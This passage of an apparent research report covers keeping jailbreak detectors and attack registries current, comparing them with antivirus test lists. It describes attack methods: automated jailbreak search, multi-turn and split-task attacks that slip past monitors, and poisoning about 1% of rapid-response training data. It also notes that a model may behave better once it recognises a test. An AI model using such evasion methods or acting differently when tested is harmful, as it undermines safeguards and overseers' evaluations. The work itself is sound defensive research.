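3. The developer adds those prompts to the training set, treating the detector's labels as correct.
4. The developer trains a new detector on the whole set, uses it for the following week, and repeats the process.

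Over the whole period, the detector that was never retrained missed about 4% of jailbreaks, while the one retrained on its own labels missed 0.3%. Retraining with human labels for every prompt every week also gave a 0.3% miss rate, but would have been far more expensive. Self-training works here because this week's jailbreaks are similar enough to last week's for the detector to label them correctly, and learning from them prepares it for slightly different ones next week.

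It needs a good start, though. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed when the detector wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless prompts.

| Retraining | One week of labelled prompts at the start | One month of labelled prompts at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With the one-week start, self-training every two months was no better than never retraining. Retraining only on the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about was slightly worse than never retraining. The detector presumably mislabels those prompts most often, and without the easier ones there is little to correct its mistakes.

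### Attacks that resemble nothing on the list

Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on unfamiliar attacks from GCG and AutoDAN, two programs that automatically search for text that gets past a model's training. Of the attacks that produced harmful answers, the detector caught 14% of GCG's and 10% of AutoDAN's. If such attacks had appeared in ordinary traffic, self-training would have labeled most of them harmless, and the next detector would have learned to let them through.

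Their second method, active monitoring, tests what a prompt does, regardless of how it looks. If the model's answer looks harmful, another model separates the suspected exploit from the request. The system then attaches the exploit to ten other requests that models normally refuse, each involving a different type of harm. If the answers cover at least five types of harm, the system counts the prompt as a universal jailbreak.

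This method caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks. On the main dataset, it missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts but only 4.1% of those that had produced harmful answers. Many of the attempts it missed had failed anyway. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, ten times the false-positive rate the researchers set for the self-trained detector, so they suggest using it to show analysts possible new attacks. It examines a prompt only after the model has answered, so the first person to use a new jailbreak may well succeed.

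### Newer attacks, newer models

All of this applies to the fairly simple jailbreaks of 2023. Researchers still use the dataset. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) reports that its multilingual detector caught 96.6% of the jailbreaks in it, but this result doesn't show how well the detector catches newer ones.

Attacks spread over several messages are harder to catch. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that scored the conversation after every turn and raised an alarm if signs of harm built up. Of 6,000 conversations with six models, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in 12% of these and 15% of the others, so an alarm was, if anything, weak evidence that no jailbreak had succeeded.

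*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests monitors for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, on prompt injection and on harmful jobs that a user has split into smaller steps. Monitors that judged the content of the text did not carry over to prompt injection. Monitors that judged the agent's actions could tell harmful runs from harmless ones in both cases, but on the split-up jobs their first alarm fell in the harmful part of the run only 33–50% of the time. They also flagged runs in which the agent had refused. The test cases are synthetic, so rates in real use may differ.

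A detector can also decay when attackers do nothing new. Some detectors are probes, which read the internal activity of the model they protect. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines what happens if a developer updates the model but keeps the old probe and alarm threshold. The developer can rerun a stored set of harmless prompts to see whether false alarms have increased, but also needs a stored set of labelled attacks to see whether the probe now misses more of them.

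### One example and a thousand variants

If a detector can't label a new kind of attack, somebody has to find an example and update the detector with it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much one example helps. For six attack strategies, they asked a language model to write variants of each example for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 per strategy. They then compared five ways of using the variants, on three models.

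Retraining the detector worked best. With one example per strategy, it cut the success rate of those strategies by 99.6% on average, and of altered versions (such as the same trick with a different cipher) by 93.6%. Most of the benefit came from training on variants of the examples. Without these variants, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across both groups, compared with 1.3% with the full set. Another method had a language model write text patterns to block, much like antivirus signatures. It also learned quickly from single examples, but its effectiveness dropped more on the altered versions.

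Peng and colleagues chose the alterations in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting a prompt until it got past the updated detector. They also point out that responding quickly is a poor defence if a single harmful answer can do serious damage, because defenders can respond only after an attack has succeeded.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people the company had invited to attack its classifiers. The company split the prompts by date and trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, while false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Splitting by date gives better evidence than splitting at random, but the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking an older classifier and had no chance to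 adapt to the new one.

Building the new classifier took 30–40 minutes, and evaluating it took one or two hours. Deployment could add days, and Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers in one to ten days. Most of the delay therefore comes from finding the attack and releasing the fix. Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak for these models would be available on at most one day in five to ten. If each fix took five days, a new jailbreak could appear every 25 to 50 days without exceeding that rate.

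In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Claude Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained classifier blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases by the end of the month, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic didn't say how many more.

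Updates can also make a classifier less strict. Fable 5 launched with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice, then retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests then went to the weaker model. Narrowing the classifier seems to have taken longer than blocking one more technique, presumably because the developer has to work out which of many blocked requests were harmless.

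OpenAI tries to find attacks before anybody uses them. In December 2025 it updated the agent in its Atlas browser after an automated attacker, itself an AI model, discovered a new class of prompt injection. ITPro reports that OpenAI keeps training new versions of the agent against this attacker, giving priority to attacks that currently work. This changes the agent itself as well as the safeguards around it. If defenders find an attack first, the lag can be zero, but only for attacks that the automated attacker finds. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

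### Noticing that an update is due

A detector can treat prompts unlike its training data as possible new attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a small detector that does this. It represents each prompt as a point, measures the distance to the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt, and flags the prompt if both distances are unusually large. It then learns from the flagged prompts by adjusting a small number of added parameters, which helps it retain what it learned earlier.

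Yang and colleagues tested it on ten known types of jailbreak. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreak prompts as unfamiliar, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. It usually reached its best performance on a new type after two updates, each using one prompt. On ordinary prompts, its F1 score after the updates was about 85%, compared with 80% for the best alternative.

But the test included no unusual, harmless prompts. One of the ten attacks translates a harmful request into Zulu, and the detector learned from examples that were all attacks. It may have learned to block any prompt in Zulu, and the check on ordinary prompts would not have revealed this.

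The opposite problem is harmful content that looks ordinary. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update its commercial detector. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmless, and check them. The system keeps every prompt that the current detector misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, along with a sample of the rest. It then retrains the detector and tests it on the new threat and earlier ones.

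An update takes 16–24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40–90 hours by hand. In its first two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that has little training data and that the models writing the examples handled badly. The system doesn't yet cover longer conversations.

The researchers compared Sangfor's detector with AdaptiveGuard on six of the threats. AdaptiveGuard did fairly well on the jailbreaks but never detected two categories of misinformation, because their wording was ordinary. On one of these, misinformation about territorial sovereignty, its F1 score was 19%, against 99% for Sangfor's detector, but the correct label there may vary by government. Sangfor chose the threats from its own traffic, which probably favours its product. On a separate set of published role-play attacks, AdaptiveGuard scored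 slightly higher.

Detectors can also examine many prompts together. Someone who sends hundreds of variations on an attack may leave a pattern that no single prompt reveals. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* compares the model's internal activity on a batch of incoming prompts with its activity on prompts known to contain no attacks. A statistical test determines whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, and which features account for the difference. The method needs no examples of the new attack. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) also monitors streams of prompts, and tests this approach by withholding one source of attacks at a time. The study combines the monitor with an ordinary guardrail only on Llama 2, a model from 2023.

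Ordinary traffic dilutes the attacks and makes them harder to detect. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) shows how serious this can be for a related problem, in which many accounts work together to copy a model through its answers. A monitor caught one narrow kind of campaign 94% of the time when these accounts produced roughly half or more of the traffic. Pooling prompts from all accounts helped to find campaigns padded with ordinary questions, but different versions of that method raised false alarms in 12–28% of the weeks with no attack, or about 6 to 15 times a year. An analyst could perhaps handle that many, but the method is too unreliable to justify automatically blocking a week's traffic.

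### What a registry can supply

A few new examples do more to keep a detector current than many old ones. Sangfor's original detector had about 200,000 training records, yet it caught only 43% of requests for help with gambling, a category its customers wanted blocked. An update with 2,740 new records raised this to 99% and cut the false alarm rate on harmless gambling questions from 18% to 1.5%. Five updates for other threats raised the F1 score on requests disguised as mathematics from 58% to only 69%. A sixth update, which targeted that disguise, raised it to 97%.

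Developers can generate variants themselves, so a registry would help them more by quickly sending one confirmed example of each new family than by collecting another thousand versions of an old one. Correct labels can also make up for a small collection. In Piet and colleagues' experiment, starting with a week of data worked as well as starting with a month of it, if people labelled everything that came afterwards. Labelling everything is too expensive for any one company, but a shared registry could label the new families once for everybody.

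Each entry needs a date, both so that detectors can be tested on later attacks and because a jailbreak's severity changes over time. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. This would have been severe in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

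The registry should also include harmless prompts that resemble the attacks. Sangfor's original detector already caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts, but it also blocked 67% of harmless ones, a problem that a list of attacks alone could not have fixed. Retraining on both kinds cut the share of harmless prompts blocked to under 2% and hardly changed the share of harmful prompts caught.

Some of the collecting can be automated. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a detector that searches for new research on jailbreaks and imports prompts from public datasets. When the detector misses an attack while checking the prompt but catches it while checking the answer, it saves the prompt as a candidate entry. Importing datasets without checking them is risky, however, given that Piet and colleagues had to discard nearly two-thirds of JailbreakHub.

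Attackers may also submit entries designed to damage the detectors trained on them. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, found that corrupting about 1% of the training data in a rapid-response system could make the updated detector miss up to 96% of jailbreaks, or flag every harmless prompt of a chosen kind. The corrupted submissions were working jailbreaks, so checking that a submission works would not have stopped them. Someone would also have to inspect the variants that a language model writes from each submission. Sangfor still has staff confirm every new threat before an update, partly to make this kind of poisoning harder.

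## What happens when a list of attacks is used as a test

A tester can run a product against every entry on a list of known attacks and count what gets through. Antivirus testers began doing this in the 1990s with a shared list of viruses, and by the end of the decade most products scored close to 100%, so the scores barely distinguished them. People who test AI models with lists of harmful prompts have run into some of the same problems.

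### The WildList

Joe Wells started the WildList in 1993 because only a small share of the thousands of known viruses seemed to be infecting real computers. Volunteer reporters, most of them at antivirus companies, sent in samples. A virus had to copy itself to qualify, and the sample had to come from a real customer, according to one reporter's account on the site of the security company Cyren. A virus joined the main list once two reporters had sent it in. Bontchev explains in *The WildList* that this rule kept out flukes and stopped a vendor from promoting an obscure virus that only its own product could detect. Viruses with a single reporter went into a second part of the list, which testers ignored even though some of those viruses were common in one region.

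Bontchev, who also reported viruses to the list, thought most infections never reached it. One virus, W97M/Groov.A, uploaded a file to his employer's server each time it copied itself. The company received several hundred thousand uploads, which suggested tens of thousands of infected machines, but only two samples it could report. Users mostly reported viruses that their software couldn't handle. Another researcher, Alan Solomon, showed this with Cascade, a virus that people thought had died out. He released a version of his product that could not remove it, and received many reports. Virus Bulletin's *The WildList* (1995) includes a rule that removed any virus nobody had reported for over a year, so the list may have lost some viruses because every product could handle them.

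Several organisations certified products against the list. For years, Virus Bulletin gave its VB100 certificate only to products that detected every listed sample and flagged no clean files. In 1999 the list had two or three hundred of the more than 43,000 known viruses, and one large vendor said publicly that it would concentrate on the listed ones. Participants in the WildList could also get the samples used in the test, an objection Harley and Lee mention in *Call of the WildList*. Most products ended up with nearly the same score, and Bontchev called the test a "quality equalizer".

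eWeek reported that 17 of 37 products still missed the certificate in a test on Windows Vista, including products from McAfee, Sophos and Trend Micro. But an all-or-nothing rule exaggerates small differences. In a test with 2,800 samples, roughly the number in later VB100 tests, a product that misses one sample in 2,000 at random would fail about three times in four, and one that misses one in 10,000 would fail about one time in four, though a customer would hardly notice the difference between them.

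By 2007 the list also no longer reflected the malware that people were encountering. Marx and Dessmann (2007), in *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList!*, counted about 225,000 new malware files a month, while the WildList was gaining about 20 entries. Many of the files were minor variants, but the list also excluded trojans, which don't copy themselves and made up 83% of new malware in one company's figures. Only 11 of the 84 named reporters submitted anything for May 2007. Each edition was 40 to 70 days old when it appeared, and some testers used a three-month-old edition to give vendors time to catch up.

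Virus Bulletin's *A commitment to quality and reliability* (2008) defends the list as a "limited, but unquestionable subset" of malware, and the test as a regular check on a vendor's competence. That seems fair. Bontchev had similarly argued in 1999 that failing the test showed a product was bad, while passing showed only that it was worth considering. Vendors put the certificate on their boxes anyway, and customers could easily take it for proof of quality.

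### Samples that vendors have not seen

Virus Bulletin changed its test in stages. According to its *VB100 methodology*, it first allowed products to miss up to 0.5% of the malware and added a separate test on a wider range of recent samples. A later version of the methodology no longer mentions the WildList. That version uses 1,000–2,000 recently collected samples and grades products from A+, for detecting at least 99.5%, to D, for at least 75%. A product fails if it detects less than 75% or flags more than 50 of 100,000 clean files. As of 2026, vendors pay to take part, and Virus Bulletin normally tests each product every three months. It still describes the test as a certification and not a way to compare products.

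The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include security companies and test labs, runs the Real-Time Threat List. Members upload at least 200 samples a day in return for full access, and the list receives about 75,000 samples a month, according to AMTSO's *The Real Time Threat List (RTTL)* (2025). Each test lab can apply for its own daily quota of samples, which AMTSO shares more widely only after 24 hours. Most vendors can't use the list to write signatures for those samples during that time, so the test measures whether their products recognise malware without a signature.

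Fresh samples are harder to check. AMTSO considers about 90% of the submissions malicious. If a lab used them all without checking, a perfect product would seem to miss about 10% of the malware, twenty times what Virus Bulletin once allowed. Labs therefore have to validate samples. Virus Bulletin does this five or six working days after a test begins and discards any that are unsuitable.

Fresh samples don't guarantee that scores will differ between products. AV-Comparatives (2016) ran the first public test that used the Real-Time Threat List and reported that nearly all the vendors earned the certificate. The WildList later closed. AMTSO built a direct replacement called ThreatList, but stopped the project after trials in 2024–25 and planned to move its main features into the Real-Time Threat List.

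### Lists of harmful requests

Four early test sets for AI models date from 2023 and 2024. AdvBench has about 500 harmful requests. HarmBench has 510, including some that involve copyright or images. JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar topics, and collects jailbreak prompts. StrongREJECT has 313 requests. Its scoring method checks whether an answer would help someone do harm, because a jailbroken model sometimes agrees to help and then writes nonsense.

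Benchmarks such as HarmBench are mostly lists of requests a model should refuse, and the tester adds the jailbreak. A request for help with a bomb will be just as harmful in ten years, but a trick for getting an answer may stop working within months. This is partly why HarmBench has lasted. Cisco (2026) still counts it among the widely used safety benchmarks, though it criticises such benchmarks for testing only one message at a time.

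In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) measured how much the added jailbreak matters. They took 200 HarmBench requests and ran existing attack programs against four small open models to produce many disguised versions of each request. They then selected 500 of these prompts in several ways and tried them on ten other models. The table compares the results with those of older test sets. Its last column shows how many of the 45 pairs of models had clearly different scores, meaning that their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

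| Test prompts | Average success rate | Pairs of models told apart |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests | 18.4% | 34 |
| The same requests with older "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks | 27.4% | 34 |
| WildJailbreaks, a fixed set from 2024 | 63.2% | 39 |
| New prompts, chosen at random | 53.1% | 39 |
| New prompts, the best for each request in turn | 73.3% | 38 |
| New prompts, the most successful overall | 81.8% | 32 |

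The older jailbreaks raised the requests' success rate by only nine percentage points, presumably because developers had trained their models to refuse them. New disguises raised it by up to 63 points. Some of that gain comes from picking the best prompts, but even a random selection of the new ones succeeded about twice as often as the older jailbreaks. Testing these models only with the older set would have made them seem much safer than they were.

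WildJailbreaks is also a fixed set, and it distinguished as many pairs of models as any of the new sets. A fixed set can evidently stay useful for a while if it is hard and varied enough at the start.

### Other ways a fixed set misleads

Test items can end up in a model's training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) reviews evidence that this is common and that larger models memorise more text word for word. *M-GATE* (2026), which presents a translation benchmark, adds that testers can sometimes detect the problem but can't undo it. Neither paper deals with jailbreaks, where training on test items is partly good because a model that has learned to refuse a listed attack is safer against that attack. However, its score shouldn't be treated as an estimate of how it handles attacks that aren't on the list.

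A model that can search the web may find the test while taking it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) looked for this in medical and general knowledge tests. Leaks revealed more than the benchmark's metadata on about 30% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older test, compared with 1% in the newer MedXpertQA. In a safety test, an agent that found its prompt on a public list could work out that it was in a test, and might behave better than usual.

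Near-duplicates make a test look more precise than it is. If half of 500 different prompts succeed, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. If the prompts are really 50 groups of ten near-copies that succeed or fail together, the margin is about 14 points. Piet and colleagues' dataset repeats its JailbreakChat exploits many times, so a developer could greatly improve a model's score by blocking a few popular ones. Zhang and colleagues' most successful set has a related weakness, since its 500 prompts cover only 155 of the 200 original requests.

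Most tests also rely on an AI model to judge the answers. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, published a draft jailbreak test whose judge labelled 17.1% of unsafe answers safe and 29.7% of safe answers unsafe. If those rates applied to every model, the test would report about 30% unsafe answers for a model that never gave one, and a real difference of ten percentage points between two models would show up as about five. MLCommons accepts that these errors are too large for high-stakes decisions.

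A judge can also get worse over time. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons tuned the judge for its main safety benchmark on answers from several existing AI systems. A newer model may give kinds of answers that were not in that set, such as partial help with a warning. Replacing the judge would deal with this, but the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones unless someone had kept the old answers and could score them again.

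A model can also refuse an attack worded exactly as it is on the list and still comply with a variation. Researchers who adapt their attacks to the target have repeatedly got past defences that did well on fixed test sets. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who did this would get unsafe answers substantially more often than their benchmark does.

### Regenerating the prompts

Zhang and colleagues designed their method so that a tester could rerun it whenever new models or attacks appeared, which takes far less work than writing a new set of prompts by hand. To check whether a new set would rank models in the same order, they built a second one that shared no prompts with the first. The order changed for only four of the 45 pairs of models. Leaving out one family of models when generating the prompts made little difference to that family's scores, so the method doesn't seem to be biased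 against the models it uses.

When the attack prompts in a test are regenerated, models may keep the same ranking, but their scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. If attacks succeed against a model 40% of the time on one set and 50% on the next, the model may have become weaker or the prompts may have become stronger. The tester can find out which by running the old prompts again, which requires keeping the old set.

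Making the prompts as strong as possible can also make models harder to tell apart. The most successful set distinguished fewer pairs of models than the plain HarmBench requests did, because most of its prompts worked on most models. This is the reverse of the WildList problem. A test separates products best when some pass an item and others fail it, so a maintainer who wants to rank models should choose prompts of varied difficulty.

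The method can find only what existing attack programs produce. The experiments were also only in English and included no harmless prompts.

### Hiding the prompts

MLCommons tries to keep its official test prompts secret. The first full version of AILuminate has 24,000 prompts, which suppliers wrote for 12 kinds of harm. Half are for the official test, and the other half are practice prompts that developers can ask to see. MLCommons also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. If a model did much better on the old prompts than on the new ones, its developer might have trained it on the old ones. The judge that marks the answers is secret too, because a developer with a copy could use it to filter out answers that would lose marks.

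Using separate practice and official prompts probably protects well against memorising the test, but less well against learning its style. MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool, so training a model on the practice prompts should raise its score on the official ones, even if the model is no safer against prompts from other sources. MLCommons discourages methods that raise the score without making the model safer, and can permanently ban a model from the benchmark if it finds that the developer broke the rules.

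The attacks are also hard to keep secret during the test. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the prompts there, and the developer could save them.

Grades given at different times are not fully comparable. Every grade except the top one depends on how a model compares with a reference, the weaker of the two best-scoring small open models. If the reference gives unsafe answers to 2% of the prompts, a model with the same rate gets "Good". If the reference later improves to 0.6%, that model gets "Poor" without having changed. Relative grades suit a buyer, who wants to know what is normal now, but someone tracking progress needs the underlying percentages. MLCommons requires developers to label results from old versions as obsolete.

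To earn the top grade, "Excellent", a model must give unsafe answers to no more than 0.1% of prompts, or 12 out of 12,000. MLCommons set this strict limit to encourage progress. But its judge errs on the side of calling answers unsafe, and a perfectly safe model would miss the grade if the judge wrongly flagged 13 of its answers.

Some evaluators keep nearly everything private. *M-GATE*, for instance, publishes a leaderboard and a few examples that aren't in the test. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the test or find mistakes in it. Bontchev made this complaint in 1999 about the certifier ICSA, which required products to detect the viruses on the WildList and 90% of a secret collection. He asked how many viruses the secret collection contained and how ICSA had chosen them.

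Virus Bulletin has a reasonable compromise. It tells each vendor which samples its product missed and gives the vendor at least a week to dispute them. This exposes errors, but it uses up the samples, so Virus Bulletin needs new ones for later tests. Malware testers can replace their samples because tens of thousands of new ones arrive every month, but jailbreak testers probably can't unless somebody sets up a similar supply of new attacks.

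### Attacking the models live

A tester can attack each model and measure how hard it is to break, instead of keeping a set of prompts. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports such a test of four leading models. The research group built a toolkit that automatically recombines known jailbreak techniques, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and similar attacks. The group looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as those that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one.

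Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break in every area, and $24 for cyber attacks alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000. This difference is much more informative than a few points on a benchmark where every model does well. The cost also suggests how much effort would deter a casual attacker.

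However, the figures are easy to overinterpret. They apply to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's toolkit without much skill, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The cost presumably depends on what a developer charges for each prompt, so a price cut could make a model look weaker without any change to its safeguards. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks, which limits how far outsiders can check the results.

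A pilot study for AILuminate suggests why live testing is worth the effort. The company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. Techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on another, so a fixed set of attacks developed against one model may make a different model look safer than it is.

Live testing is expensive, and its results are hard to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues point out that small changes in the setup of an automated attack can greatly change how often it succeeds, and that different models may receive different prompts and unequal effort. FAR.AI reduced this problem by testing all four models with the same toolkit under the same conditions. Comparisons over time will be less reliable, because the group plans to add new attacks as they appear. If a model costs less to break next year, its safeguards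 might be weaker, or the toolkit might be better.

### When a fixed set is the right test

A fixed set of prompts is a very good way for a developer to check whether a change to a model broke anything. Suppose the old version fails 50 of 500 prompts and the new version fails 65. If the two versions had been tested on different random sets of prompts, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. But suppose they were tested on the same prompts, and 45 prompts broke both versions, 5 broke only the old one, and 20 broke only the new one. A split as uneven as 5 to 20 would arise by chance only about once in 250 times. The developer can also read those 20 prompts to see what went wrong.

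Near-duplicates would weaken this evidence, and the developer must not train on the test prompts between versions. The test can show that the new version has lost some protection it used to have, but not that it is safe. Such a loss is often enough to justify holding back a release. Cisco suggests that companies consider doing so when a model gets worse on the most important known types of attack.

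Fixed sets also let other people reproduce a result. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this advantage for tests of AI systems that fix software bugs. A tester could reasonably use one fixed set to compare versions and a fresh set to estimate current risk, and report the two scores separately.

Old attacks are still worth testing because many models still fail them. MLCommons' draft jailbreak test used publicly known attacks, and 35 of the 39 text models it tested got a lower grade under attack than without it. Some of the jailbreaks that worked in FAR.AI's test used components that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. A developer could have used a free public list to find at least some of these weaknesses before release.

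## What an entry must record when the target is an AI model

Suppose a developer takes a year-old jailbreak from a public list, tries it once and gets a refusal. The model may have become safer, or the attack may always have worked only one time in five, or only on another company's model, or only with a setting that the list doesn't mention. The security company Zafran's post *No CVE, No Problem* points out that vulnerability records usually assume a defect with a clear cause, steps that reproduce it, known affected versions and a vendor who will fix it. But a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and the cause of a flaw may lie in the model, the data it retrieves or its configuration.

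### What counts as one attack

If somebody submits 500 rewordings of one role-play trick, and all of them work on eight companies' chatbots, a registry of exact prompts gains 500 entries, or 4,000 if it keeps a separate entry for each product. A registry of techniques gains one entry, and a registry of underlying weaknesses probably gains none, because it already has an entry for models that follow instructions they shouldn't. The lifetimes in the table are rough guesses.

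| Unit of record | Coverage | Precision | Useful lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | Word-for-word copies only | Almost perfect, since few harmless users would type it | Weeks or months for blocking, years as a test item |
| Technique | Most rewordings, if a detector can learn the pattern | Lower, because harmless prompts can look similar | Months to years |
| Underlying weakness | Every attack that exploits it | None to measure, as there is nothing to match | As long as developers build models in the same way |

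Changing one word of a prompt defeats an exact match, just as changing one byte of a file defeats a file hash. Matching on the technique holds up better. Peng and colleagues' retrained detector, for example, also stopped most altered versions of an attack. But technique matching is less precise, and Sangfor's original detector blocked many harmless role-play prompts.

MITRE's weakness catalogue has had an entry for prompt injection since 2024. CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a copy of that entry, explains that models are designed to treat all instructions as legitimate, so they often can't tell which ones are malicious. The revision history in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* shows that the text drew on suggestions made as early as March 2023. Three revisions between September 2025 and April 2026 changed only references, examples and links to other entries. The description could stay the same even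 if thousands of new jailbreaks appeared.

The technique seems the best unit for a registry of AI attacks. Each entry could include a few exact prompts as evidence and link to the weakness behind the technique. Someone would still have to decide where one technique ends and the next begins. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) contain a useful test for a similar problem. Two software flaws should get separate numbers if a vendor can fix them independently, and a single number if nobody is sure.

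For jailbreaks, two prompts would belong to the same technique if a detector trained on one also stopped the other. By that test, most of Peng and colleagues' altered attacks were the same technique as the originals. But a cruder detector might stop only the originals, and its owner would count the altered attacks as a separate technique. A maintainer who used this test would have to pick a reference detector and tell users which one it was.

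### Retesting an attack that works only sometimes

In an invented example, a tester tries a jailbreak 40 times in March on a hosted model (one that runs on its developer's servers) and gets a harmful answer 12 times. The success rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 45%. The developer then retrains its classifier. In April the tester tries the jailbreak another 40 times, and it fails every time.

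The fix almost certainly helped, since a split as uneven as 12 to 0 would arise by chance only about once in 5,000 times. But the attack may still work occasionally. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* is 7% and *n* is 40. The April result is therefore still consistent with a true rate of roughly 7%. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

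Ruling out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 failed attempts in a row. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker with 100 tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The entry therefore needs more than the prompt and a label such as "fixed":

| Field | Invented entry | Why a later user needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, as well as the product's name | The developer may have put a new model behind the same name |
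| Date | 3 March | It helps identify the model if the developer publishes no version number |
| Settings | Default randomness, web search off | At the lowest randomness, 40 tries may produce nearly the same answer 40 times |
| Number of tries | 12 successes in 40 | Three successes in 10 is also 30%, but the interval runs from about 11% to 60% |
| Judge | Two people read every answer | Another judge might count different answers as harmful |
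| Harm reached | 4 usable answers, 8 vague ones | Vague answers may be of little use to an attacker |
| Last retest | 10 April, 0 successes in 40 | The developer may have changed the model since |

The number of successful attacks reported can depend as much on the judge as on the attack. A judge as error-prone as the one in MLCommons' draft jailbreak test would label about 12 of 40 safe answers as successful attacks, the same number as in March.

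Keeping the last field current would take many prompts. A registry with 1,000 techniques that tried each one 40 times on ten models would send 400,000 prompts per round, which is on the scale of FAR.AI's whole study. If the aim is only to learn whether an attack still works, the maintainer could send far fewer by stopping at the first success. An attack with a 30% success rate would need between three and four tries on average, so most of the prompts would go to attacks that seem to have stopped working. Stopping early gives a poor estimate of the success rate, so the maintainer would still need the full 40 tries for attacks whose rate matters.

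### CVE numbers for AI software

Prompt injection can get an ordinary CVE record when it affects a particular piece of software. One such record covers a flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, that could let an attacker use prompt injection to read the contents of a private issue (a post in a project's task tracker). The record, as CIRCL reproduces it, lists the affected versions and classifies the flaw under MITRE's prompt injection entry. An administrator running version 17.7.3 can see that 17.7.4 fixes the problem without needing an estimate of how often the attack succeeds.

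Jailbreaks fit the CVE rules less well. The current rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, forbid numbering authorities from accepting or refusing a flaw solely because it involves AI. A vulnerability must harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product, or allow somebody to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". A model that explains how to make a weapon has leaked no private data and is still running normally. The developer's ban on such answers could count as a security policy, but the rules don't settle whether it does.

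Another rule probably excludes many jailbreaks. Under it, getting past "inherently imperfect detection" should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The rule seems to cover a jailbreak that gets past a classifier, but it is less clear that a model's own training to refuse counts as detection. The CVE Program's 2024 rules instead made an exception for a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". Under that wording, an AI company that advertised protection against a particular jailbreak would have found it harder to refuse a CVE number when the protection failed.

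The supplier normally gets the first chance to assign a CVE number. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and similar behaviour from its CVE policy and asks people to report them through other channels. It also generally won't reserve numbers for flaws on its own servers. If a supplier refuses to assign a number to a publicly disclosed flaw, a body that supervises numbering authorities must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another authority to assign the number.

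OpenAI's approach to server flaws makes some sense, since customers have no update to install. But a company that used the service before the fix might still want to know whether someone could have read its data. The CVE format could handle such cases, because it has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services, and a record can identify an affected product by date as well as version.

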